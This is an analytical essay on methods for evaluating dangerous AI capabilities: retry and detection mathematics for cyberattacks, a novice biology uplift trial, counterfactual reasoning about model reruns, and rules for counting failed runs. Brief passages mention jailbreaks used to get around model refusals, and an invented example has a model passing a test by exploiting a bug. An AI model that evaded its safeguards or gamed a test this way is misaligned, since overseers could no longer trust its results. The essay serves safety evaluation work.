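The technical setting can rule out retries even when the attacker is willing to make them. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) contrast a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords with a downloaded program that the attacker can reset and attack as often as she likes. They therefore give the attacker many attempts when the target can be reset and only one when the effects of earlier failures persist.

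But an attacker who gets one attempt at a live system may be able to practise first by studying the system, building a copy and attacking the copy until the model succeeds reliably. Wei and colleagues consider an attacker who improves a model in this way without help from experts or stronger models. They allowed themselves eight hours on one H100, a chip used to run and train AI models. Within that limit, they raised the success rate of an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, on a set of beginners' hacking puzzles by more than 40% relative to its starting rate. The puzzles were much easier than a company network, and a copy may omit the defences that make the real system difficult. Still, an evaluator shouldn't assume that an attacker with one real attempt will use an unpractised model.

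### When a failure can end the campaign

Most attackers have more than one chance but not unlimited retries. In a simple model of their situation, each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and a failed attempt ends the campaign with probability *d*, perhaps because the defenders notice it and shut the attacker out. After any other failure, the attacker tries again from the same position.

Let *S* be the probability that the campaign eventually succeeds. The first attempt succeeds with probability *p*. With probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), it fails but the campaign continues, and the chance of eventual success is again *S*. So

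*S* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*S*

Solving for *S* gives

*S* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

If *p* is 0.01 and *d* is also 0.01, *S* is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0099), or about 50%. If *d* is 0.5, *S* is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.495), or about 2%. The same model, with the same success rate per attempt, is therefore about 25 times as likely to break into the company with the lower *d*.

| | *d* = 0.01 | *d* = 0.1 | *d* = 0.5 | *d* = 1 |
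|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.01 | 50% | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| *p* = 0.1 | 92% | 53% | 18% | 10% |
| *p* = 0.3 | 98% | 81% | 46% | 30% |

When *d* is 1, the attacker has only one attempt and *S* equals *p*. When *d* is 0, an attacker with enough money and time will eventually succeed however small *p* is, provided it is above zero. The formula also has a simple form in terms of odds:

*S* / (1 − *S*) = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] / *d*

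Halving *d* therefore doubles the odds that the campaign succeeds, whatever *p* is. A company that raises *d* from 0.01 to 0.5 by watching its network more closely cuts an attacker's odds to a fiftieth of what they were.

Expected cost per success does not depend on *d*. A campaign lasts 1 / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*) attempts on average. Multiplying this by *c* and dividing by *S* gives *c*/*p*, which is Irregular's figure. With *p* at 0.01 and attempts at $1 each, the expected cost per success is $100 for both the attacker with an even chance and the one with a 2% chance. This average is right for a criminal who can start again elsewhere for free, but it is of little use to a spy with one target.

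Losing a campaign usually costs something even for a criminal, who may have to rent new servers or find another way in. If each lost campaign costs *F*, the expected cost per success becomes

(*c* + (1 − *p*)*dF*) / *p*

With *F* at $1,000, the success that previously cost $100 costs $1,090 when *d* is 0.01 and $49,600 when *d* is 0.5. At *d* = 0.5, the cost of running the model is a tiny part of the total.

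The formulas assume that *p* and *d* stay the same from one attempt to the next. But *p* may fall if defenders spot a failed attempt and strengthen the system without shutting the attacker out, and it may rise if the attacker learns from failures.

### Recognising a success

Retries help only someone who can tell when an attempt has worked. In hacking this is often easy. Wei and colleagues point out that an attacker who breaks in will usually see data or gain privileges that she didn't have before.

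The check can even be automatic. Anthropic built a test called SCONE-bench around smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. The model has to write an attack that increases the attacker's balance by a minimum amount in a simulation, which a program can check. Schneier (2025) reports in *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts* that GPT-5 found two previously unknown flaws, worth $3,694 in the simulation, at a cost of $3,476, or about $1,740 per flaw. The total profit was $218.

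A checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers is a different matter. In Iyengar's analysis, a checker accepts right answers with probability τ and wrong ones with probability *f*, and the user picks at random among the accepted answers. As the number of attempts grows, the chance of ending up with a right answer approaches

τ*p* / (τ*p* + *f*(1 − *p*))

If the checker never rejects a right answer, τ is 1 and the formula matches the one for campaigns, with *f* in place of *d*. The two match because a user who accepts a wrong answer stops looking, just as an attacker who has been shut out stops trying. If *p* and *f* are both 0.01, even unlimited attempts give only about a 50% chance of a right answer. An attacker who also faced a 1% risk of being shut out after each failure would have about a 34% chance.

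Checking each answer several times may not help. On one set of mathematics problems, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight language models acting as judges. Brown and colleagues had similar difficulty picking out the right answers among thousands of samples without an answer key.

If acting on a wrong answer does harm, stopping early can be best even when attempts are free. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* assigns the user a reward for each correct program and a penalty for each faulty program that passes the tests. The best number of attempts was often below ten. Problems still unsolved after many attempts tend to be hard, and on hard problems a larger share of the programs that pass are faulty. When the penalty was larger than the reward, the best number of attempts with the weaker models was sometimes zero.

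### Novices in a laboratory

Retries and checks are slower in a laboratory. Someone following bad advice may need several days to discover that her cells have died, and then has to work out whether the advice or her technique caused it. This is one reason a model's scores on written biology questions may overstate how much it would help a beginner.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading language models of the time, with safety filters off, and 76 to use the internet without language models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials.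 They could try each task as often as they liked.

To pass the main test, a participant had to keep human cells alive through three rounds of growth, assemble two pieces of DNA, and produce enough particles of a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is far too small to show that the models made people worse at the work.

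For the DNA task, participants could send up to four samples of each piece for sequencing every day, and got the results within 24 hours. Sequencing showed whether the DNA was right, but not what to do differently if it was wrong. The models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials for this task. Participants with language models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without them, but were about equally likely to ask for the right ones. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to notice a bad answer or ask a useful follow-up question.

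The models seemed to help with some of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and the people with models succeeded about six days sooner on average. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that access to the models would multiply the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They ran this analysis after seeing how few people had completed the main sequence, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

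Because completion rates were low, the trial could also easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is good evidence against a very large benefit from those models for such novices, but it can't rule out a modest one.

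The study gives much less information about later models. Participants mostly used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks. A later model that suggested the right DNA sequences could remove one of the main obstacles, though it might still not teach someone to handle cells without contaminating them. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. People with laboratory training might also get more from the 2025 models than these novices did, because they could recognise the models' mistakes.

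A terrorist group would face difficulties that the participants didn't, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, but it could also have more than eight weeks. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. METR (2026) observes in a post on the trial that studies of this depth often don't fit into developers' release schedules. Developers may therefore have to decide on a new model using laboratory evidence about an old one.

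### Prices, attackers and absent defenders

One objection to judging capability by cost is that prices keep falling. Erol and colleagues found that the cost of a correct answer to complex mathematical problems roughly halved every few months between May 2024 and February 2025. In the smart-contract study, according to Gizmodo, the token cost of running the models fell by 70% in six months. A similar fall in the cost of GPT-5's search would raise its profit from $218 to about $2,650 without making the model any better at finding flaws. Irregular proposes repeating the tests regularly or reporting the number of tokens as well as the price, so that readers can recalculate the cost later.

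Attackers also differ in what they pay and in what else they could do with the money. Bowley, in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, estimated that each April success on The Last Ones cost about $2,900 to $3,500, while a human expert would charge $1,750 to $2,625 for the same work. The model's cost is a guess, extrapolated from the price and record of an older model. Bowley also assumed that the expert would need 14 hours, but AISI's published estimate is about 20, which would raise the fee to between $2,500 and $3,800. At the May checkpoint's 60% success rate, Bowley's figure of $880 per attempt would give about $1,470 per success. Someone planning a crime also might not be able to hire an expert at the market rate, and would risk being reported to the police.

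A more serious difficulty is that most test ranges have no defenders. AISI's results for The Last Ones give an estimate of *p* on an unguarded network but not of *d*, and *p* might be lower if the network were defended. Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, a newer benchmark, should give a more realistic *p* because it uses real systems with their normal protections, such as authentication and barriers between services. To estimate *d*, evaluators would also need people or software to watch for the attack and shut the attacker out.

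The philosophical objection is that a capability should be a property of the model. If capability depended on expected cost, Mythos Preview could gain the ability to take over a network when Anthropic cut its prices and lose it when Anthropic raised them, even though the model itself had not changed. A toxicologist can determine the lethal dose of a poison without knowing who can afford it, and an evaluator should likewise be able to determine what a model can do without knowing what it costs to use.

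This is a good objection to treating cost as part of the definition of a capability, but not to using cost to judge how dangerous a capability is, which is what Irregular mostly does. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that danger comes from the relationship between a model's skills, the person using it, the steps they have to complete and the environment. A model that can explain how to enrich uranium is of little use to someone without centrifuges, but may help a government that already has them.

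Quantitative risk estimates take the same approach. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates how AI affects the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) multiplies the number of attacks by their chance of success and the harm each success causes. It also sorts attackers into five tiers, from unskilled people who attack in bulk to governments. In such a calculation, a price drop that leads to ten times as many attacks adds as much harm as a tenfold rise in the success rate, other things being equal.

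An evaluator can measure the success rate and the tokens used per attempt for a stated task and set of defences. It takes different expertise to estimate an attacker's budget, ability to check results and losses after a failure, and those estimates can change even if the model doesn't. The evaluator should publish the token use alongside the success rate, because a reader with a different attacker in mind can't redo the calculation from the final cost per success alone.

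## What must stay the same for another run to count as a retry

To judge whether a model could have succeeded in a run it failed, an evaluator has to consider runs that never took place. Some differ from the failed run only in their random draws, while others have a better prompt, more tools or no refusals. If she counts every possible run, almost any model can do almost anything, but a run exactly like the failed one would only fail again. She therefore needs a *similarity ordering*, a rule that ranks possible runs by how close they are to the actual attempt. The closer a run is, the more evidence it gives about what the model can do.

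### The closest possible world

Philosophers developed such rules to explain counterfactuals, sentences like "If she had dropped the cup, it would have fallen". Robert Stalnaker in 1968 and David Lewis in 1973 gave similar accounts, which most philosophers now accept in outline. Both use possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. On Stalnaker's account, the sentence is true if the cup falls in the world most like ours in which she drops it.

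Stalnaker assumed that there is always exactly one closest world, and Lewis disagreed. If the composers Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, they might both have been French or both Italian, and neither possibility seems closer to the facts. On Lewis's account, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when some world with both A and C is closer to ours than any world with A but without C. The claims that they would both have been French and that they would both have been Italian are therefore both false.

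Everything then depends on what makes worlds close. Ordinary resemblance gives bad results, as Kit Fine showed in 1975. Suppose that if President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war. A world in which he presses it and a fault stops the signal is far more like ours than a world in ruins, so ordinary resemblance would make this sentence false. Lewis replied in 1979 with a ranking of what matters, in order of importance:

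1. Avoid large, widespread violations of the laws of nature.
2. Keep the largest possible region of space and time exactly as it actually is.
3. Avoid even small, local violations of the laws.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate resemblance.

A small violation of the laws of nature could make Nixon press the button. A second small violation could stop the signal, but traces of what he had done would remain, so that world would match ours only approximately, which adds little to its closeness. Erasing every trace would take a large violation. So the war happens in the closest world where he presses the button.

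### Departing at the last moment

In *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* (2025), Hájek argues that this whole approach is mistaken. One of his targets is Lewis's second priority. Hájek did not click his fingers last year. Lewis's ranking implies that if he had, he would have done so at midnight on New Year's Eve, because a later click leaves more of the actual year unchanged. Hájek finds this absurdly specific. The problem is worse for a radioactive atom that did not decay last year. The ranking implies that if it had decayed, it would have done so in the last second of the year, even though that was the least likely second.

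Lewis's ranking would make almost every failed run of a language model look inevitable. Suppose an evaluator asks what would have happened if the model had written something different at some point in an attack. The ranking treats the run that preserves the most of the actual one as the closest, and that is a run that differs only at the last token. By then the attack has already gone wrong, so the new run fails too. Lewis devised the ranking for worlds without chance, not for language models, and an evaluator who borrowed it would learn only that a failed run still fails when its ending changes.

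Hájek also objects to looking only at the *most* similar worlds, so better criteria of similarity would not be enough for him. Most people he asked rejected the sentence "If we were in Rome or Baghdad, we would be in Italy". Yet if Rome is easier to get to, we may be in Rome in all the closest worlds, which would make the sentence true. An evaluator would make the same mistake if she removed a comma from her prompt, got a refusal and concluded that the model would have refused any other prompt.

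Chance raises the same difficulty. If nobody tossed a fair coin, it is wrong to say that it would have landed heads if tossed, but any similarity ordering that ranks the heads worlds closest implies this. Lewis tried to solve the problem by counting remarkable coincidences as making a world less similar to the actual one. Hájek replies that this supports the gambler's fallacy. If 20 heads in a row would be remarkable and 19 would not, a coin that had landed heads 19 times would have to land tails next. By the same reasoning, a model with a 50% success rate would be certain to succeed after enough failures.

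Hájek would replace similarity with conditional chance. On his account, "if A had happened, C would have had probability *p*" is true when

ch_*t*(C | A) = *p*

Here ch_*t* gives the chances at a time *t* shortly before A would have happened, when things could still have gone either way. If the April version of Mythos Preview has a success probability of 0.3 on The Last Ones, an eleventh run would have had a 30% chance of success. On Hájek's account, it is false that the run *would* have succeeded, because a plain "would" requires a chance of 1. By this standard, most everyday counterfactuals are strictly false, including the one about the cup, which a sudden updraft might have lifted. Hájek accepts this and calls them approximately true. Others who base counterfactuals on chance, such as Hannes Leitgeb, require only a very high chance. Evaluators can ignore this dispute because they need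 only the probability.

### From the nearest run to a weighting

Conditional chance tells an evaluator how to treat the random draws within one context. It is less help in choosing the contexts. "If someone had run the model again" leaves the prompt open, and the chance that she would have used one prompt instead of another depends on her habits, which have nothing to do with the model. She has to choose how much each context should count. If *p*(*c*) is the success probability in context *c* and *w*(*c*) is its weight, with the weights adding up to 1, the result is

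Σ *w*(*c*) *p*(*c*)

Looking only at the nearest context gives it a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of success with each of 99 ordinary versions of a prompt and never succeeds with the hundredth, because it contains an odd phrase. If the odd version is the most like the original, the model scores 0 under the nearest-context rule and about 79% under equal weights. The equal-weight score is much better evidence of a general ability because it reflects all 100 versions.

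When someone such as an attacker can choose the context, the evaluator should look for the highest success rate among the contexts within that person's reach, rather than the average. If a model always succeeds with three of ten prompts and never with the other seven, its average success rate is 30%, but an attacker who finds one of those three prompts will succeed every time.

### Keeping the random draws or drawing again

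Computer scientists disagree about whether an evaluator should keep a run's random draws or make new ones to find out what the model would have written in that run with a different prompt.

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, keep them. They use a construction called Gumbel-max, which separates a model's probabilities from its luck. For each possible token *t*, the sampler draws a random number *u*_*t* from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. It then picks the token with the largest value of

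log *d*_*t* + *u*_*t*

where *d*_*t* is the probability that the model gives to the token. This selects each token exactly as often as its probability requires. Once the random numbers are fixed, nothing else is left to chance, so anyone can change the prompt, keep the numbers and calculate what the model would have written.

In an illustration by Chatzi and colleagues, a model generates a reply that gives its favourite colour as blue, the colour of the sea. If they change "blue" to "purple" and reuse the same random draws for sampling, the reply goes on to mention lavender. With new draws, it continues by thanking the user for asking and changes the subject.

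Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator to reproduce the draws later. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, start instead from a finished text. They work out which random numbers could have produced it and sample from those.

In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2026) argues for sampling again. On this view, the model's sampling is simply random, and the actual output gives no information about what a different prompt would have produced. An evaluator can therefore run the new prompt and treat the results as the counterfactual outputs.

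The two methods can differ greatly. Suppose a model attacking a network has three possible first moves, each one token long, and chooses the mail server. The evaluator then asks what the model would have done if the prompt had been reworded.

| First move | Original prompt | Reworded prompt, new draws | Reworded prompt, same draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail server | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| Database | 25% | 40% | 20% |
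| Login page | 25% | 20% | 0% |

The last column follows from the Gumbel-max rule. The mail server is twice as likely as the login page under both prompts. It was chosen over the login page in the actual run, so with the same random numbers it will be chosen over the login page again. The database has become more likely relative to the mail server, so it might now be chosen instead. With Gumbel numbers, the chance that the mail server is chosen under both prompts is 1/(1 + *a* + *b*), where *a* is the larger of the database's two probability ratios to the mail server and *b* is the larger of the login page's. Here *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.5, so the chance is 0.4. The mail server is chosen half the time under the original prompt, so when it is, the chance that it is chosen again under the new one is 0.4/0.5, or 80%. The database is chosen the other 20% of the time.

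If only the database leads to a successful attack, the rewording would have given this run a 20% chance of a good start with the same draws and a 40% chance with new ones. The difference disappears over many runs. With the same draws, the 25% of runs that originally chose the database would all choose it again, and by the same calculation 20% of the other 75% would switch to it, for a total of 40%. Whether a retry keeps the same draws therefore matters for questions about one particular run, but not for a model's average success rate with the new prompt.

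Keeping the same random draws also requires an assumption about how those draws determine the output, and no experiment on the model's outputs can check it. Beckers describes two ways of adding hidden randomness to the same simple model. Both give the same output probabilities for every prompt, but one implies that a different prompt would certainly have changed the answer, and the other implies that it certainly would not. Chatzi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and choose Gumbel-max partly because it keeps the new text close to the old. Ravfogel and colleagues also acknowledge it, and they justify Gumbel-max by its long use in research on decision-making.

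This closeness is a drawback when the aim is to measure ability. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that the method raises the probability of the token the model produced. After a failure, it therefore tends to repeat the choices that led there. Gumbel-max can also shift the probabilities of answers the model did not give. In an example that Beckers takes from other work, two such answers have probabilities of 40% and 60% with new draws but 35% and 65% with the old ones, and nothing about the actual answer justifies the shift.

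Keeping the same random draws is more useful for comparing two prompts, because it removes some of the chance variation between them. The advantage probably fades during a long attack, because once two runs have diverged, the same random number may select a machine's name in one and a verb in the other.

A plain retry runs the model again on the same prompt, so it needs new random draws. Neither method describes this, because both imply that if the prompt stays the same, the output would too.

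### Five orderings applied to one record

Evaluators also have to decide what may change besides the draws. There are at least five plausible answers:

- **New draws:** the prompt, tools and task stay the same.
- **Rewordings:** the evaluator may also rephrase the prompt or replace the task with an equivalent one.
- **User contexts:** any prompt and setting that people can reach through the released product counts, in proportion to how often they use it.
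- **Attacker effort:** any context that a stated person could build counts, and those that take less effort are closer.
- **Changed weights:** the evaluator may also train the model further, with less training counting as closer.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can take over a small test network. She runs it 100 times under each ordering and concludes that the model can do it if it succeeds at least half the time. All the numbers are invented.

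| Ordering | What she runs | Successes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| New draws | The original prompt and network | 60 | Can |
| Rewordings | New wording, renamed machines, database moved | 15 | Can't |
| User contexts | Typical requests through the public app | 1 | Can't |
| Attacker effort, one day | The best set-up a skilled programmer can build | 30 | Can't |
| Attacker effort, one month | The best set-up the same programmer can build | 70 | Can |
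| Changed weights | The original prompt, after training on 500 worked attacks | 90 | Can |

These results have a simple possible explanation. The model had memorized the machines' names from a published guide to this network, so it usually could not find its way around when the names changed. The public app refused nearly every request. The programmer got around the refusals in a day and spent the rest of the month building tools that helped the model keep track of the network. The additional training taught the model how to attack networks of this kind.

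A lower threshold would change some of the verdicts, but they would still disagree. At 10%, the model counts as able to take over the network on every ordering except user contexts. Reporting a success rate of 60% would not resolve the disagreement either, because each of the other rates is just as accurate for its own set of runs.

### How well each ordering works

An ordering is more useful if it excludes luck, excludes contexts that supply the answer, allows measurement and fits the harm in question.

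| Ordering | Excludes luck? | Excludes supplied answers? | Can evaluators measure it? | Harm it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New draws | Only luck in sampling | No | Easily | Repeated use of one set-up |
| Rewordings | Mostly | Memorised answers, but not hints | Yes, if they agree on what is equivalent | Use on many similar tasks |
| User contexts | Yes, with a fair sample | No, if users supply them | Mainly the developer | Accidents and casual misuse |
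| Attacker effort | After rerunning the best set-up | Mostly | Roughly | Deliberate attacks |
| Changed weights | After rerunning the trained model | Only if training is limited | With access to the weights | Misuse of open or stolen models |

New draws are a sensible place to start because an evaluator needs only the model and the original set-up. With a hundred runs, a lucky sequence of tokens is unlikely to mislead her. But every run uses the same prompt, so more runs do not help if the prompt itself was lucky. The 60 successes in the invented record are real, but they depend on the model having memorised the network's machine names.

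Rewordings reveal that kind of dependence, and an ability, as people usually understand the word, should survive them. But reasonable people can disagree about which tasks are equivalent. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, took command-line tasks and changed one feature of the computer the model worked on. For example, a folder where a successful solution had saved its files might become read-only. They kept the instructions and scoring the same. Across seven models, average success fell from 84.1% to 53.4% on one set of tasks, from 63.6% to 37.6% on another and from 56.2% to 39.8% on a third.

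The changes also reversed the order of the two models' scores. GPT-5.4-mini solved 94.5% of the original tasks in the first set and Kimi-2.6 solved 92.7%, but on the altered tasks Kimi-2.6 solved 74.7% and GPT-5.4-mini solved 61.9%.

These drops are probably larger than ordinary variation between computers would cause, since Singh and colleagues kept only changes that broke a known solution. Telling the models about the change in advance recovered about 72% of the loss on the first set, so most of the difficulty was in discovering the change and responding to it. Someone who thinks a competent programmer should notice a read-only folder will count the altered task as a retry, but others could fairly call it a harder task.

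User contexts are best suited to measuring harms that arise when many people use a product in ordinary ways. A developer can sample its own usage records, but outsiders usually can't, and the mix of requests changes as people find new uses. The low figure in the invented record would reassure a company worried about teenagers asking the app for help with hacking. It would be of little use for judging the risk from a criminal willing to spend a month on the problem, because hardly any user requests are like his.

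Counting a run with changed weights as a retry is, by contrast, too generous. With enough suitable training, a model can learn to do things it could not do before, so success afterwards may reveal more about the training than about the original model. Even narrow changes can have wide effects. Ravfogel and colleagues held the random draws fixed while making targeted changes to models, and found that edits meant to affect gender also changed unrelated parts of the text. Harding and Sharadin's convention treats a model with different parameters as a different model. But if anyone can download and retrain a model, its developer should still care about what the retrained version can do.

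### Ranking contexts by an attacker's effort

Attacker effort has the best claim to be the right ordering for a dangerous capability. Let *E*(*c*) be the least effort that a particular attacker would need to build context *c*, starting from the model as released. The best success rate available for effort *e* is then

*P*(*e*) = max {*p*(*c*) : *E*(*c*) ≤ *e*}

For the programmer in the invented record, *P* is at least 0.3 at one day and 0.7 at one month.

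The effort needed to reach a dangerous context is what keeps an attacker from it. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's refusals, may be a page of nonsense that no ordinary user would write. Ranking contexts by resemblance would put it far from a normal request, even though an attacker can copy it from a website in seconds. Effort also puts prompts, tools and further training on a common scale. If retraining an open model takes an afternoon and writing a good set of tools takes a month, the retrained model is the nearer threat.

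Ranking by effort also handles contexts that supply the answer. Someone who already knows all 32 steps of The Last Ones can type them into a prompt in a minute, but anyone else has to work them out first, and that work counts towards the effort. The evaluator therefore doesn't need a separate rule about how much help is too much. If the steps are already public, the prompt takes little effort to write, but the attacker could also follow the steps without the model. The evaluator can allow for this by comparing what the attacker achieves with and without the model for the same effort.

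The effort an attack takes depends on the attacker. A programmer may find it easy to connect a model to new tools and hard to judge its chemistry, while a chemist may find the reverse. A successful attack using the same model may take one person a day and another a year, so an ordering by effort has to specify the attacker. Like expected cost, the ordering can also change when the model does not. If someone publishes the programmer's set-up, *P* at one hour could suddenly rise to 0.7.

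Measuring *P*(*e*) is a bigger practical problem. A test team that finds a good set-up in 30 days has shown that 30 days is enough for people like them, but someone else might find one in an hour. The figures for *P*(*e*) are therefore always lower limits, and they are most likely to be too low where attackers are more inventive than testers.

An evaluator can therefore use new draws and rewordings to support a claim about ability, and then use the effort required to estimate who could turn that ability into an attack.

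Effort is also not symmetric. Building a set of attack tools may take a month, but deleting them takes a second. Effort is therefore not strictly a *metric*, a mathematical measure of distance that must be the same in both directions. It can still satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that if an attacker can get from *a* to *c* by way of *b*, the effort from *a* to *c* is no more than the effort of the two stages added together. Mathematicians call a distance that satisfies this inequality but isn't symmetric a quasimetric.

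The asymmetry causes no problems if everyone measures from the same starting point, because a similarity ordering only has to compare each context with the actual one. People make mistakes when they call two contexts "close" without saying which one they are starting from. For example, AISI tested the Astra models on Zero Energy with their cyber safeguards switched off. A developer can switch the safeguards back on in a moment, but an attacker who meets the protected model may not be able to switch them off as easily.

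### Retries that begin with a failure

A retry in the same session may differ from a clean one even if the user changes nothing, because the model can still read its earlier attempt. That attempt has become part of the prompt. Let *p*_*i* be the chance of success on attempt *i* if all the earlier ones have failed. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is then

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*_*k*)

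This equals pass@*k* only if *p* stays the same. It could rise as the model learns from its mistakes, or fall if the earlier attempt leads it back to a bad idea.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LongPuzzleBench*, compared clean retries with retries that kept a memory of the failure. In their game Bolt Unscrew, a player frees boards by moving screws into empty holes, and loses without warning once the last hole is full. When an AI agent failed a level, the researchers restarted the level in three ways, with the agent's memory of the failed attempt cleared, kept in full, or replaced with a summary the agent had written.

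None of the 126 retries completed the level, and 79% ended in exactly the same dead end. Agents that kept the full history returned to the dead end at least as often as those without it. The summaries were little help because they got the cause wrong. All 24 listed missed clicks or missing information as the cause, and none mentioned running out of holes. Fifteen recommended continuing the failed plan in the next attempt.

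The retries without memory failed too, so memory cannot be the main reason for the repetition. On one level, the agent took the same path in 10 of 12 retries. New random draws can change a model's wording without changing its plan, in which case many retries may be little better than one. The retries came only from levels the agents had already failed, so the results are weaker evidence about levels on which they sometimes succeed.

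Recognising the failure was not enough either. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol 24 boards that it could finish only by undoing moves or restarting. It recovered on 8 of them, and on 23 when it was told in one sentence that the board needed recovery. But across the tests in which agents received such a message, 34 of the 45 that recovered then built a new dead end, typically within about two minutes.

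Repeated attempts did lead to success in one case. On a hard level of the same game, GPT-6 Astra, which could also write and run code, reached a dead end without freeing a single board in each of its first five attempts. It completed the level on the eighth. A human player needed three attempts. An evaluator who stopped after five would have recorded only failures, all of the same kind.

Singh and colleagues found similar repetition within single attempts. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised that something about the computer had changed in 80.6% and 80.0% of runs, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5% of runs and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. The models that coped worst with changes were generally more likely to retry an approach that had already failed. A model based on GPT-5.5 labelled the runs, which might have favoured GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 also had a much higher success rate on the altered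 tasks.

Including changed environments in training can reduce the problem. Qwen3-8B, a small model, solved 27.6% of the altered tasks after such training, compared with 11.1% after ordinary training.

If a model tends to repeat itself across attempts, an attacker would do better to change the prompt or suggest another route after each failure than to rerun the same set-up. Ten identical retries may therefore understate what that attacker could achieve in ten attempts. To estimate that, an evaluator would have to let a person or another program change the context between attempts, and count the effort this takes.

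## Whether a failed attempt was a real attempt

Repeated runs measure a model's ability only if each run is a real attempt at the task. If many of the failures were not real attempts, the estimate of *p* will be too low.

Suppose an evaluator runs a model 20 times on one task, with these invented results. The model succeeds 5 times and gives a wrong answer 6 times. It refuses 3 times, a server crashes twice, and twice the scoring program can't read the model's reply. In the last 2 runs, the model passes by exploiting a bug in the test. Her estimate depends on which runs she counts:

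| Runs she counts | Successes | Runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them, with cheating as failure | 5 | 20 | 25% |
| All except the crashes | 5 | 18 | 28% |
| All except crashes and refusals | 5 | 15 | 33% |
| All except crashes, refusals and unreadable replies | 5 | 13 | 38% |
| Only the honest successes and wrong answers | 5 | 11 | 45% |
| Honest successes, wrong answers and cheating, with cheating as success | 7 | 13 | 54% |

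An evaluator should decide which failed runs count as real attempts before she sees the results. She should also publish the number of runs of each kind, so that readers who disagree with her rules can recalculate the success rate.

### Faults, unreadable answers and refusals

A fault outside the model is the easiest case, because the run shows nothing about the model and the evaluator should repeat it. *HippoCamp* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for this. The benchmark has AI agents answer 581 questions about the files on three composite people's computers, such as what one of them usually does each week for their health. Yang and colleagues rerun an attempt only if the output is empty or unreadable, a tool fails, or the run hits a hard time limit. The new run gets the same question, environment and budget. A wrong answer still counts as a failure.

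That last condition matters most because if the researchers also retried each wrong answer once, they would be reporting pass@2 as pass@1. A model with a *p* of 0.3 would appear to succeed 51% of the time.

Timeouts are harder to classify because a model can run out of time through its own mistakes. Suppose a model finds a good plan in 30% of runs and always succeeds with it. In the other 70% it follows a bad plan, and half of those runs time out while the other half finish but fail. If timeouts count as failures, the model's success rate is 30%. If the evaluator reruns each timed-out attempt until the model finishes, the rate rises to 46%, because 30 of every 65 finished runs succeed. The problem is probably small in *HippoCamp*, whose main results come from runs that limit an agent's steps or tokens and have no artificial time limit.

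Other benchmarks are stricter about timeouts, or define them more narrowly. *MathlibPR* (2026), which tests models on proposed changes to a library of formal mathematics, records a coding agent's timeout or invalid output without allowing a rerun. For language models without an agent's tools, it resends a failed request up to three times, and if the reply has the wrong format, it shows the model the error and asks again up to twice. *SWE-Clar* (2026), a test of software projects, by default stops a run after 900 seconds in which neither the model nor its tools make progress. This catches a stalled connection without penalising a model that is working slowly.

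*SWE-Clar* also limits retries after a fault. After an execution error, the test program resumes from a saved point, but it records a failure after five retries at the same point. If the scoring breaks, the program scores the same work again without letting the model redo it. In *SWE-PolyVision* (2026), testers who replace a faulty run keep both records, so an outsider can check that the first run was discarded because of a fault and not because of a poor result.

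Rules about which failures count as real attempts can affect the best scores. In *HippoCamp*, the leading system was ChatGPT Agent Mode, with 62.8% accuracy on questions of fact and 48.3% on questions about a person's habits and preferences. It often gave incomplete answers, so Yang and colleagues had to rerun those questions, and they warn that this made its measured performance vary more between runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored near zero in its own agent mode because it could not reliably reach the files, and they left it out of their main results. The near-zero score is a good reason to be cautious about buying that product, but it is weak evidence of how well the model would answer if it could read the files.

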